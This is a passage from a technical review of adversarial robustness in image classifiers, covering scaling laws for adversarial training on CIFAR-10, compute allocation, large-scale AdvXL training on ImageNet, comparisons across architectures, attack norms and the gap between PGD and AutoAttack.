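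A straight line converts the loss to accuracy under the same PGD attack:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

Together, the two formulas predict a gain of 2.9 points when a network grows from 36 million to 267 million parameters on the same data. The Pang and Gowal pairs, which were not used in the fit, gained 2.2 and 2.7 points under AutoAttack.

Because the formula's terms are added together, it gives the same benefit from size at every amount of data. This is only an approximation. The 6-million-parameter network did worse than predicted on the largest sets of good images because it was too small to make use of them. Bartoldson and colleagues left runs with fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million good images out of the main fit, but including them hardly changed the constants.

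### Image quality

The quality of the synthetic images enters through B' and E'. The measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero when they match. With the fitted constants, the two quantities are

$$E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}, \qquad B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}$$

Worse images raise the loss floor and shrink the part of the loss that more images can remove. The next table applies these formulas to three of the image sources and to a perfect source. The last column is the accuracy under PGD that an infinitely large network with infinite data would reach.

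| FID of the training images | Floor E' | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hypothetical) | 0.48 | 90% |
| 1.65 (best source) | 0.56 | 84% |
| 6.79 | 0.67 | 76% |
| 14.26 | 0.74 | 70% |

The best network in the study scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. According to the formula, no network trained only on the worst images in this table could match that, whatever its size. The ceilings are extrapolations to infinite size, which no real run comes close to. The formula also fitted poorly when Bartoldson and colleagues included their worst image source (FID 35.54), so they built a more complex version to cover it.

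### Dividing a compute budget

Larger networks and more images both cost compute. The training compute, in arithmetic operations, is close to

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

The factor is large for two reasons. One run of a wide residual network on one picture takes about 290 operations per parameter, because a convolution applies each weight at many positions. Adversarial training also needs the equivalent of 27 runs per picture: 20 for the ten attack steps, one for the clean output that the attack uses, two for the outputs that enter the loss, and four for the gradient that updates the weights. For language models, the factor is about 6.

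With compute fixed, a network that is 1% larger must train on 1% fewer images, which lowers the size term by 0.24% and raises the data term by 0.23%. The loss is therefore lowest where the two terms are almost equal, and this split is called compute-optimal. The best N and the best D therefore both grow roughly as the square root of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues put the exponents at 0.48 and 0.52, so with four times the compute, the best network should be about twice as large and train on about twice as many images. Hoffmann and colleagues found almost the same division for language models in 2022.

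Wang, Pang and colleagues used about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to train their record network, which has 267 million parameters, on 100 million images, counting repeats. As an example, the table shows four ways to divide that compute, using the formula with an FID of 1.65.

| Parameters | Images | Size term | Data term | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1,335 million | 0.118 | 0.060 | 70.3% |
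| 79 million | 338 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 71.2% |
| 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 70.8% |
| 1,000 million | 27 million | 0.046 | 0.147 | 69.2% |

At 267 million parameters, doubling the number of training images would add about 1.2 points of robust accuracy, while doubling the network's size would add about 0.7 for the same extra compute. With this compute budget, a billion-parameter network would do worse than a 20-million-parameter one because it would see too few images. A larger network therefore achieves its full gain in robust accuracy only if the number of images grows too.

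Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that a network half the best size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more training compute, by training on about 2.2 times as many images. A developer who will run the network many times may prefer the smaller one.

### Testing the law

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction by training new networks. WRN-82-8 has 79 million parameters and was trained with the same compute as the earlier record. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the 267-million-parameter network. The other networks they trained on this budget were larger, and accuracy fell as size increased.

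The 0.9-point improvement is about twice what the formula gives for changing the split alone. Part of the improvement probably comes from the data, because the new network trained on images from several good generators and repeated few of them, while the old one trained on each of its 50 million images about twice.

The best network, WRN-94-16, has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Its robust accuracy was 2.1 points higher than the 79-million-parameter network's, but it took about seven times as much compute to train.

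### Why robust training might need so much data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. In their artificial task, each input has many coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each combination. One more coordinate contains the label itself as a tiny number.

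An ordinary classifier uses the tiny coordinate and is always right. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. Prach and Lampert make the table at least 64 times as long as the training set. The training set then covers at most one entry in 64, and the classifier can do no better than chance on the rest, so its accuracy under attack stays below 51%. A perfectly robust classifier exists because the table is a fixed function, but no learning method can find it from so few examples, even with a larger network.

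Prach and Lampert report that more training data reliably improved robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they call the amount of data its main determinant. Their robust networks could fit the training set, so a lack of capacity did not limit their performance. This evidence applies only partly to adversarial training, because they mostly used networks with a built-in limit on how fast the output can change, and they measured guaranteed accuracy under small l2 changes to the image.

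### Total compute

Debenedetti and colleagues asked what compute buys, however developers spend it. Their 320 runs varied the network from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, the number of attack steps from 1 to 10, and the length of training. They sorted the runs into 19 bins by compute, kept the most accurate run in each, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

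The fit covers only two orders of magnitude and explains 76% of the variation. It also includes compute that would be wasteful under the scaling law, because no run had more than a million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues' networks gained slightly more from added compute. They went from 71.59% to 73.71% with seven times the compute, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.015, or about 2.5 points for each tenfold increase. The two groups therefore got similar returns on compute, even though one of them allocated its compute much more carefully.

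### Vision transformers and the record

The scaling law describes one family of networks, and a different design can beat it. The ViT-B/2 transformer that Wu, Song and colleagues presented at AAAI 2025 has a third of the parameters of WRN-70-16 and does 22 billion operations per image instead of 39 billion. After training for the same number of epochs as the WRN-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues, it reached 71.31% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69%. The difference is small, and the transformer used a different optimizer. That optimizer raised the accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by only 0.1 points, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

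Their experiments also allow a comparison between a larger network and longer training at roughly equal compute. ViT-L/2 took about 3.3 times as long per training step as ViT-B/2 on the same hardware and gained 0.86 points. Training ViT-B/2 three times as long gained 1.21 points. This agrees with the finding that the larger wide residual networks had trained on too little data, although the longer ViT-B/2 run mostly repeated old images.

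Doing both gave the best result. ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack (74.94% in the paper's main results table) and 95.76% on clean images. Counting repeats, it was trained on as many images as the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, which had led RobustBench since July 2024. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 1.26 points higher, with fewer parameters and fewer unique images, but it probably used nearly 50% more computation per image. RobustBench accepts new entries, so the top score in late 2026 may be higher.

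### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated their law far beyond the networks they had trained. With perfect synthetic images, the loss floor is 0.48, or about 90% accuracy, but getting near it would take an enormous amount of compute. With images of the quality available to them, the law predicts about 80% accuracy at 10²⁵ operations, roughly 7,000 times the compute of their best network. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, which they estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

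The exact ceiling depends on the formula. The more complex version has a loss floor of 0.52, which converts to a ceiling of 87%. A third method, which only tracks the lowest loss at each level of compute, has no floor. These are extrapolations over nine orders of magnitude, so they support a ceiling well below 100% better than they support any particular number.

### When an attack changes what people see

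A ceiling on robust accuracy below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group labelled every attacked picture, marked their confidence as low or high, and then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked pictures.

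People did about 25% worse on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones, and each of the three did at least 21% worse. Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most people made the same mistake as the network, usually because the attack had drawn features of another animal or object. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

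To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, they assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack. They then added the average number that people labeled correctly among the other 2,629, which gave 90.46%, close to the law's ceiling of 90%. Using GPT-4 instead of people gave 85.31%.

The agreement between the law and the human study is weaker support than it looks. The study had only three raters, all from one research group and already familiar with the dataset. The assumption about the 7,371 pictures pushes the estimate up. However, the raters misclassified more than one in ten of the clean versions, so some of their errors come from tiny, hard pictures and not from the attack. The attack also targeted the network, and one designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further.

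Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The network's accuracy had to rise because it had misclassified every removed picture. A fair comparison with another network would need a new set of ratings, since AutoAttack produces different pictures for each network.

Training images can also end up with wrong labels. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks like a dog, or like something between the two, after the ten-step attack used in training. Adversarial training would still teach the network to call it a horse. If such images are common, part of the loss floor may come from training on wrong labels, and choosing training attacks better could lower that floor without a larger network.

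## How much robust accuracy do models gain on ImageNet as they grow to a billion parameters?

At a budget of 4/255, a vision transformer with 1,013 million parameters keeps 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. One with 632 million parameters and the same training keeps 69.8%. The best earlier network had 197 million parameters and kept 59.6%, but it trained on about a thousandth as many different images. Most of the 11-point improvement over it probably comes from more data and longer training, and only a few points from size.

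Wang and colleagues trained both large transformers with AdvXL, a method they presented at the CVPR conference in 2024. They also trained smaller networks on smaller datasets, which allows a rough estimate of the effect of size.

### Training in two stages

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for a large transformer because every attack step requires computing a gradient over all the image's patches. AdvXL uses fewer patches and fewer attack steps for most of the training, then switches to full-size images and a stronger attack.

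The first stage, pre-training, shrinks each image to 112 by 112 pixels and attacks it with a single step of 4/255 (PGD-1). At this size, a transformer with 16-pixel patches processes 49 patches instead of 196, which takes about a quarter of the compute. The second stage, fine-tuning, uses 224-pixel images and three attack steps of 4/255 (PGD-3). On ImageNet-1K, the first stage covers 256 million images, or 200 passes through the dataset, and the second covers 38.4 million.

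Fine-tuning, the second stage, is shorter than pre-training but takes more computation. PGD-1 training needs two gradient computations per image, one for the attack and one for the weights, and PGD-3 training needs four. Pre-training therefore takes the equivalent of 256 × 2 ÷ 4 = 128 million gradient computations on full-size images, and fine-tuning takes 38.4 × 4 = 154 million.

Wang and colleagues tested these choices on ViT-B/16, measuring accuracy under PGD-20. Pre-training on full-size images gave 54.5%, and pre-training on 112-pixel images gave 52.5%. Randomly dropping three quarters of the patches saves as much computation as shrinking the images but gave only 46.5%, presumably because a small image still shows the whole object. One, two or three attack steps in pre-training all gave about 52.5%. The number of steps mattered more in fine-tuning, where one step gave 50.6% and three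 gave 52.5%. Without fine-tuning, the network reached only 39.3%.

Training on one-step attacks is risky. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained a ViT-B/16 on both clean and attacked images, and two one-step methods left it with no robustness. They suspect that the one-step attacks stopped fooling the network during training, so it no longer learned from them. AdvXL's ViT-B/16 did not collapse this way, since it resisted 20 steps of PGD on 39.3% of images even before fine-tuning.

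### Captions instead of labels

Web collections are much larger than ImageNet, but their images come with captions rather than class labels. To train on them, Wang and colleagues used the text encoder from a CLIP model. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that the vectors for an image and its caption move closer and those for mismatched pairs move apart.

For image i in a batch, half of the training loss is

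$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(h^I_i \cdot h^T_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h^I_i \cdot h^T_j/\tau)}$$

where $h^I_i$ is the vector of the image, $h^T_j$ is the vector of caption j, and τ is a learned scale. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the captions in the batch as the classes. The other half has the same form, with the images as the classes for each caption. The attack changes the image to raise the total. If the image shows a fox and its caption is "a fox standing on a rock in the woods", the attack moves the image's vector away from that caption and towards the others in the batch.

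The text encoder is frozen, so only the image encoder's weights change during training and the text side adds little computation. The text encoder's size made almost no difference. A ViT-L/16 scored 62.2% under PGD-20 with a base or large text encoder and 62.3% with a huge one. The networks pre-trained on web images were also trained on ImageNet-1K, so their scores measure ordinary classification into its 1,000 classes.

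### Size, data and training length

The next table gives the main AdvXL runs. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet-1K, with about 13 million images in 19,000 classes, and LAION-400M has 400 million captioned web images. Training image counts include repeats, and every run ended with fine-tuning on 38.4 million images at 224 pixels. Accuracies are in percent, and the PGD-20 attack uses a perturbation budget of 4/255.

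| Network | Pre-training data | Images seen in pre-training | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million, 112 px | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million, 112 px | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million, 112 px | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million, 112 px | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
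| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million, 112 px | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million, 84 px | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2,560 million, 112 px | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5,120 million, 84 px | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

When models are trained on ImageNet-1K alone, size soon stops helping. ViT-L gains 2.2 points over ViT-B (the paper's text gives 1.8, but the accuracies it quotes differ by 2.2). ViT-H gains only 0.2 over ViT-L and uses more than three times the compute. In the first version of the paper, from January 2024, Wang and colleagues reported the opposite order, with 55.0% for ViT-L and 54.8% for ViT-H, so the difference is best treated as zero.

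More data helped at every fixed size. For ViT-L, replacing ImageNet-1K with ImageNet-21K added 1.4 points with no extra training, and training on ImageNet-21K for three times as many image samples added another 2.2. ViT-H gained 13.3 points, from 54.9% when trained on ImageNet-1K to 68.2% when trained on DataComp-1B. Part of that gain comes from pre-training on 20 times as many image samples, and the runs don't separate this effect from that of more varied images. But longer training on ImageNet-1K alone had brought diminishing returns for ViT-L, so the variety probably matters a good deal.

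A smaller network with more data also did better at similar compute. ViT-L on LAION-400M reached 62.2% with 8.8 units of compute, while ViT-H on ImageNet-21K reached 60.5% with 8.1. On CIFAR-10, similarly, a 79-million-parameter network did better than a 267-million-parameter one with the same compute.

The ImageNet runs also fit the CIFAR-10 scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues less well because the law gives size the same benefit at every amount of data. ViT-H beat ViT-L by 0.2 points after training on ImageNet-1K and by 2.2 after training on ImageNet-21K. Repetition may explain the difference, because each ImageNet-1K image appeared about 200 times in pre-training, and a larger network can memorise repeated images more easily. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks saw each image only once.

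### What the recipe adds at a fixed size

Published ImageNet networks differ in more than size and data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks of 22 to 89 million parameters on ImageNet-1K alone, changing one part of the recipe at a time. For ConvNeXt-T (29 million parameters), accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose as follows.

| Recipe for ConvNeXt-T | AutoAttack, % |
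|---|---|
| Random starting weights, cropping as the only augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1 |
| Start from a network already trained on clean images | 41.6 |
| Add heavy augmentation (distorting and mixing the training images) | 46.5 |
| Train for 300 epochs | 48.6 |
| Replace the first layer with a convolutional stem | 49.5 |
| Attack with three steps instead of two in training | 50.2 |

The recipe added 13 points without meaningfully changing the network's size, about as much as DataComp-1B added for ViT-H. The network reached 50.2%, beating the 48.9% of RobArch-L, an earlier convolutional network with 104 million parameters. A plot of published accuracies against size would therefore mostly show differences between recipes.

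A standard ConvNeXt first cuts the image into separate 4 by 4 patches and processes each one on its own. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a convolutional stem, which has two layers of overlapping 3 by 3 filters that each halve the resolution. For vision transformers they used four such layers in place of the 16 by 16 patches. The stem adds 0.1% to the parameters of ConvNeXt-T and 3.3% to those of ViT-S. It improved l-infinity robust accuracy more for the transformer, raising ViT-S from 44.0% to 48.1% after 300 epochs.

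### Comparisons that change only the size

The parameter count reported for ViT-H/14 needs correcting before models can be compared by size. Wang and colleagues and the 2024 survey both list it at 304 million, which is the size of ViT-L, but Wang and colleagues' compute figures suggest 632 million. ViT-g took 1.6 times as much compute as ViT-H for identical training, and its 1,013 million parameters are 1.6 times 632 million but 3.3 times 304 million. The same paper describes ViT-L and ViT-H as having about two and four times the parameters of ViT-B, but the true ratios are 3.6 and 7.3.

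The next table shows the average gain per doubling in model size. The ConvNeXt rows are Singh and colleagues' networks with convolutional stems after 50 epochs of training, and the other rows are AdvXL runs.

| Networks | Parameters, in millions | Largest training set | Attack | Accuracy, % | Gain per doubling | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T to S | 29 to 50 | ImageNet-1K | AutoAttack | 47.5 to 52.4 | 6.0 | minor settings |
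| ConvNeXt-S to B | 50 to 89 | ImageNet-1K | AutoAttack | 52.4 to 54.4 | 2.4 | minor settings |
| ViT-B/16 to L/16 | 86 to 307 | ImageNet-1K | PGD-20 | 52.5 to 54.7 | 1.2 | nothing |
| ViT-L/16 to H/14 | 307 to 632 | ImageNet-1K | PGD-20 | 54.7 to 54.9 | 0.2 | patch size, attack steps |
| ViT-L/16 to H/14 | 307 to 632 | ImageNet-21K | PGD-20 | 58.3 to 60.5 | 2.1 | patch size, attack steps, image size |
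| ViT-H/14 to g/14 | 632 to 1,013 | DataComp-1B | AutoAttack | 69.8 to 71.0 | 1.8 | nothing |

Only two of the AdvXL comparisons vary model size alone, ViT-B to ViT-L on ImageNet-1K and ViT-H to ViT-g on DataComp-1B. The two comparisons of ViT-L with ViT-H also change the patch size from 16 to 14 pixels and the pre-training attack from one step to two. The extra attack step probably matters little, since it made no difference for ViT-B. On ImageNet-21K, ViT-H also pre-trained on 84-pixel images, which gave it 36 patches against 49 for ViT-L. Reducing ViT-B from 49 patches to 36 lowered its score by 2.6 points, so the 2.2-point gain from ViT-L to ViT-H may understate the benefit of size.

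For models trained only on ImageNet-1K, the gain in robust accuracy from each doubling of parameters falls from 6 points at about 30 million parameters to almost nothing above 300 million. With more training data, the gain stays near 2 points up to a billion parameters. The table mixes two attacks and two kinds of network, so the trend is more reliable than any single entry. Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt and Swin networks fit the trend, gaining 2.7 and 3.4 points from size B to size L on ImageNet-1K.

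The last increase in size, from ViT-H to ViT-g, raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points, which is only 60 of the 5,000 test images. If one network is right and the other wrong on one image in ten, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points, so the true gain could be between about 0.3 and 2.1 points. Clean accuracy was 83.9% for both.

If each doubling of parameters adds 1 to 2 points, growing from 197 million to 1,013 million parameters accounts for roughly 2 to 5 of the 11 points between the earlier record and ViT-g. The rest would come from training on a thousand times as many different images, 13 times as many images counting repeats, and larger images at the end.

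### ConvNeXt against vision transformers

The better design depends on the scale of training. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of network with the same two-stage recipe.

| Training data | Vision transformer | PGD-20, % | ConvNeXt | PGD-20, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16, 86 million | 52.5 | ConvNeXt-B, 89 million | 54.2 |
| ImageNet-1K and LAION-400M | ViT-L/16, 307 million | 62.2 | ConvNeXt-L, 198 million | 58.5 |

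ConvNeXt leads ViT by 1.7 points at the smaller scale and trails it by 3.7 at the larger. Despite the matching "L" in their names, ViT-L has 50% more parameters than ConvNeXt-L. At 1 to 2 points per doubling, that would explain about one point of the gap, so the transformer seems to have a real advantage at that scale. But model size and data both grew between the two rows, and either could have reversed the order.

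The shrunken images may also work against convolutional designs. Wang and colleagues could not train Swin transformers on 112-pixel images because their last stage would have only 3 by 3 positions, fewer than the 7 by 7 attention window. ConvNeXt reduces the image by the same factor and uses 7 by 7 filters, so much of each filter would fall outside the image in the last stage. ConvNeXt-B still beat ViT-B, but the small images might matter more in a run with billions of them.

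Singh and colleagues trained at full resolution and also found a small lead for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-1K. With convolutional stems and 250 epochs of training, ConvNeXt-B reached 56.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ViT-B reached 54.7%. They had no results on web-scale data.

### Testing on larger images

A network trained on 224-pixel images can also classify larger versions of the same photographs. Larger images should help an l-infinity attacker, who may change every colour value by up to 4/255, because a 320-pixel image has 307,200 values instead of 150,528.

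Singh and colleagues found that accuracy under attack still rose at first as test resolution increased. ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem reached 53.0% at 192 pixels, 56.1% at 224, 57.3% at 256, 57.2% at 288 and 56.6% at 320. All eight networks they tuned this way did best at 256 or 288 pixels, gaining 0.2 to 2.2 points over 224. Clean accuracy usually rises with test resolution too. At small budgets this outweighs the attacker's advantage at higher resolution, but at 8/255, testing ConvNeXt-B at 288 pixels lowered accuracy.

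Wang and colleagues list robust accuracies of 57.7% at 224 pixels and 59.4% at 320 for ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem, and credit both to Singh and colleagues. The 1.7-point gain from larger test images took no extra training but doubled the computation per image. Moving from ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L also doubles the computation, and it gained a similar 1.4 points (from 56.3% to 57.7%), although the larger network had trained on fewer images.

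Test resolution also complicates the comparison with AdvXL. After the 224-pixel stage, ViT-H scored 68.2% under PGD-20. Wang and colleagues then trained it on another 6.4 million images at 336 pixels, and it scored 69.8% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack normally gives a lower score than PGD-20, so the larger images probably added more than the 1.6-point difference. ViT-g went through the same final stage, so it can be compared fairly with ViT-H, but neither can be compared fairly with a network at 224 pixels.

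### Attacks in other norms

Wang and colleagues and Singh and colleagues tested these networks against l2 attacks with a radius of 2 and l1 attacks with a radius of 75, to see whether robustness carries over to attacks the networks weren't trained on.

| Network | Image size, px | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, radius 2 | l1, radius 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 224 | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
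| The same network | 320 | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 336 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | 336 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

For the two transformers, 336 pixels is the size in their last training stage.

The sets of allowed changes overlap only in part. Changing every value of a 224-pixel image by 4/255 far exceeds the l2 budget of 2 and gives an l1 norm of about 2,400, far above the l1 budget of 75. But the attacker can move four values across their whole range within the l2 budget, and 75 values within the l1 budget. Training at 4/255 never includes such large changes to single values, which probably explains why l1 accuracy is the lowest.

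The l2 gain of ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels, from 47.0% to 56.2%, looks much more impressive than its l-infinity gain. Most of it comes from the test becoming easier. If an attacker spreads an l2 change of norm ε evenly over d colour values, each value changes by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}}$$

An l2 budget of 2 allows a root-mean-square change of 2/√d, where d is the number of input values. At 224 pixels, that is 2/√150,528, or 1.31/255. At 320 pixels, it is 2/√307,200, or 0.92/255, which is 30% less. For a fixed l1 budget, the average change is at most the budget divided by d, so it falls by about half.

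| Image size, px | Colour values | Change per value, l2 radius 2 | Change per value, l1 radius 75 | l2 radius with the same change per value as 2 at 224 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 150,528 | 1.31/255 | 0.127/255 | 2.00 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 0.92/255 | 0.062/255 | 2.86 |
| 336 | 338,688 | 0.88/255 | 0.056/255 | 3.00 |

Enlarging an attacked image gives the same result. If the change is smooth, enlarging it from 224 to 320 pixels spreads it over about twice as many values and multiplies its l2 norm by 1.43, so a radius of 2 at 320 pixels corresponds to a radius of 1.4 at 224.

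Singh and colleagues found that only marginal gains remain when the l2 radius grows in proportion to image width, which keeps the budget per value constant. Those tests used smaller networks and 1,000 images, but they suggest that the weaker budget explains most of the 9.2 points for ConvNeXt-L. However, a larger radius also lets the attacker concentrate a bigger change on a few values, so scaling it up may make the test somewhat harder than the original.

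This correction shrinks AdvXL's lead less in the l2 norm. Wang and colleagues report a 14.2-point improvement over the previous best, ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels. The change per value differs by only 5% between 320 and 336 pixels, so resolution can explain little of the lead. It would explain much more of the gap to networks tested at 224 pixels, such as Swin-B, which scores 47.9%.

Between the largest models, ViT-H and ViT-g, size alone raised accuracy by only 0.6 points in the l2 norm and 0.7 in the l1 norm, about one standard error of a single score. Among Singh and colleagues' smaller networks, the effect of size depended on the design. With convolutional stems and 50 epochs of training, ConvNeXt's l-infinity accuracy rose from 47.5% to 54.4% between T and B, but its l2 accuracy rose from 47.8% to 50.9% and then fell to 50.1%. Vision transformers improved in every norm as they grew. From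 ViT-S to ViT-B, l2 accuracy rose from 47.1% to 54.4% and l1 accuracy from 25.9% to 31.2%.

Here, the convolutional stem affected ConvNeXt's robust accuracy more than model size did. After 300 epochs, it raised ConvNeXt-T's l2 accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% and its l1 accuracy from 14.9% to 24.5%, but its l-infinity accuracy by only 0.9 points. Singh and colleagues don't know why the stem helps so much against attacks not used in training.

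### Work since 2024

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach to build ΔCLIP, a robust CLIP model. It has a ViT-H/14 image encoder and was trained on DataComp-1B in three stages: 5.12 billion images at 112 pixels, 512 million at 224 and 128 million at 336. The number of attack steps increased from two to four during training, and the attack budget rose to 8/255 in the last stage. As in AdvXL, the text encoder stayed frozen.

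ΔCLIP classifies ImageNet images without training on ImageNet labels, by comparing each image with a short text about each class. It classified 74.8% of clean images correctly, and 60.0% of images attacked at 4/255. Two earlier robust CLIP models, fine-tuned on ImageNet with attacks at 4/255, scored 42.5% and 35.4% on attacked images in the same test. These models used the smaller ViT-L/14 and far fewer images in robust training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

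The 60.0% also isn't comparable with AdvXL's 69.8% for the same architecture. Wang, Xie and colleagues measured the 60.0% with only two attacks, both versions of APGD, on 1,000 random images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. AdvXL's networks were also trained on ImageNet's own classes. ΔCLIP is better evidence that web-scale adversarial training carries over to other datasets. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car model photographs, its accuracy under attack was 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for the better of the two earlier models.

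ViT-g's 71.0% was the highest published AutoAttack score on ImageNet at 4/255 when AdvXL appeared, though a later RobustBench entry may have passed it. Wang and colleagues measured the scores for ViT-H and ViT-g themselves, but they have released both models' weights with evaluation scripts, so other researchers can check the scores and run tests that the paper leaves out. The paper gives no l-infinity results above 4/255 for any network, so it doesn't show whether a billion parameters help against a larger budget than the one used in training.

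## Does the gap between PGD and AutoAttack shrink as models grow?

The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack usually shrinks as models grow. On ImageNet, it starts at 3 to 5 percentage points in the smallest networks and falls by roughly 0.7 points each time the number of parameters doubles. But changing the training recipe can move the gap by just as much at a fixed size. On CIFAR-10, the gap tends to shrink only when PGD uses the cross-entropy loss.

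Several of the size comparisons above use only PGD, so they would overstate the benefit of size if the gap between PGD and AutoAttack grew with model size.

### ImageNet networks tested with both attacks

The most useful data come from ARES-Bench, a benchmark for which Liu and colleagues ran 100-step PGD and the standard AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. The table lists the networks they trained themselves from four families that come in several sizes. The last column gives the share of PGD-surviving images that AutoAttack breaks.

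| Network | Parameters, in millions | PGD-100, % | AutoAttack, % | Gap, points | Share broken, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 4.3 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 56.9 | 54.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 59.0 | 56.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
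| ViT-S | 22 | 47.5 | 43.7 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Swin-S | 50 | 58.4 | 55.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Swin-L | 197 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

In every family, the largest network has the smallest gap, and the share of images surviving PGD that AutoAttack breaks falls by about half. Measuring robustness with PGD alone therefore underestimates the benefit of size. Going from Swin-S to Swin-L adds 5.5 points under PGD and 6.7 under AutoAttack. The other three families gain 1.0 to 1.7 points more under AutoAttack than under PGD.

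Comparisons across families are less informative because the training differed. Liu and colleagues trained the ResNets for 95 epochs and the other networks for 300 epochs with a different optimizer. ResNet-101 and Swin-S are almost the same size, but their gaps are 4.3 and 2.8 points. A plot of all eleven gaps against size would mix this difference between families with the effect of size.

The gap between one-step and many-step attacks also shrinks on larger networks. For ConvNeXt, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method exceeds accuracy under PGD-100 by 3.4 points at size S and 2.2 at size L. For Swin, the difference falls from 3.1 to 2.0. The loss may curve less within the perturbation budget for larger networks, which would let one step find most of the adversarial examples that 100 steps find, but nobody has tested this explanation on these networks.

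### Could chance produce the trend?

The gaps are small, and so is the test set. AutoAttack broke 26 more images than PGD on ConvNeXt-S, a gap of 2.6 points, and 16 more on ConvNeXt-L, a gap of 1.6 points.

Treating the two accuracies as separate samples would exaggerate the error. Each has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so their difference would have one of 2.2 points, as large as some of the gaps themselves. But both attacks ran on the same images, and AutoAttack breaks nearly every image that PGD breaks. The gap is therefore close to a simple count of the images that only AutoAttack breaks. If that count is K, its standard error is about

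$$\sqrt{K}$$

This is 5 images for a count of 26 and 4 images for a count of 16. The next table compares the smallest and largest networks in each family.

| Family | Count, smallest network | Count, largest network | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 46 | 29 | 17 | 8.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 26 | 16 | 10 | 6.5 |
| ViT | 38 | 25 | 13 | 7.9 |
| Swin | 28 | 16 | 12 | 6.6 |
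| All four | 138 | 86 | 52 | 15.0 |

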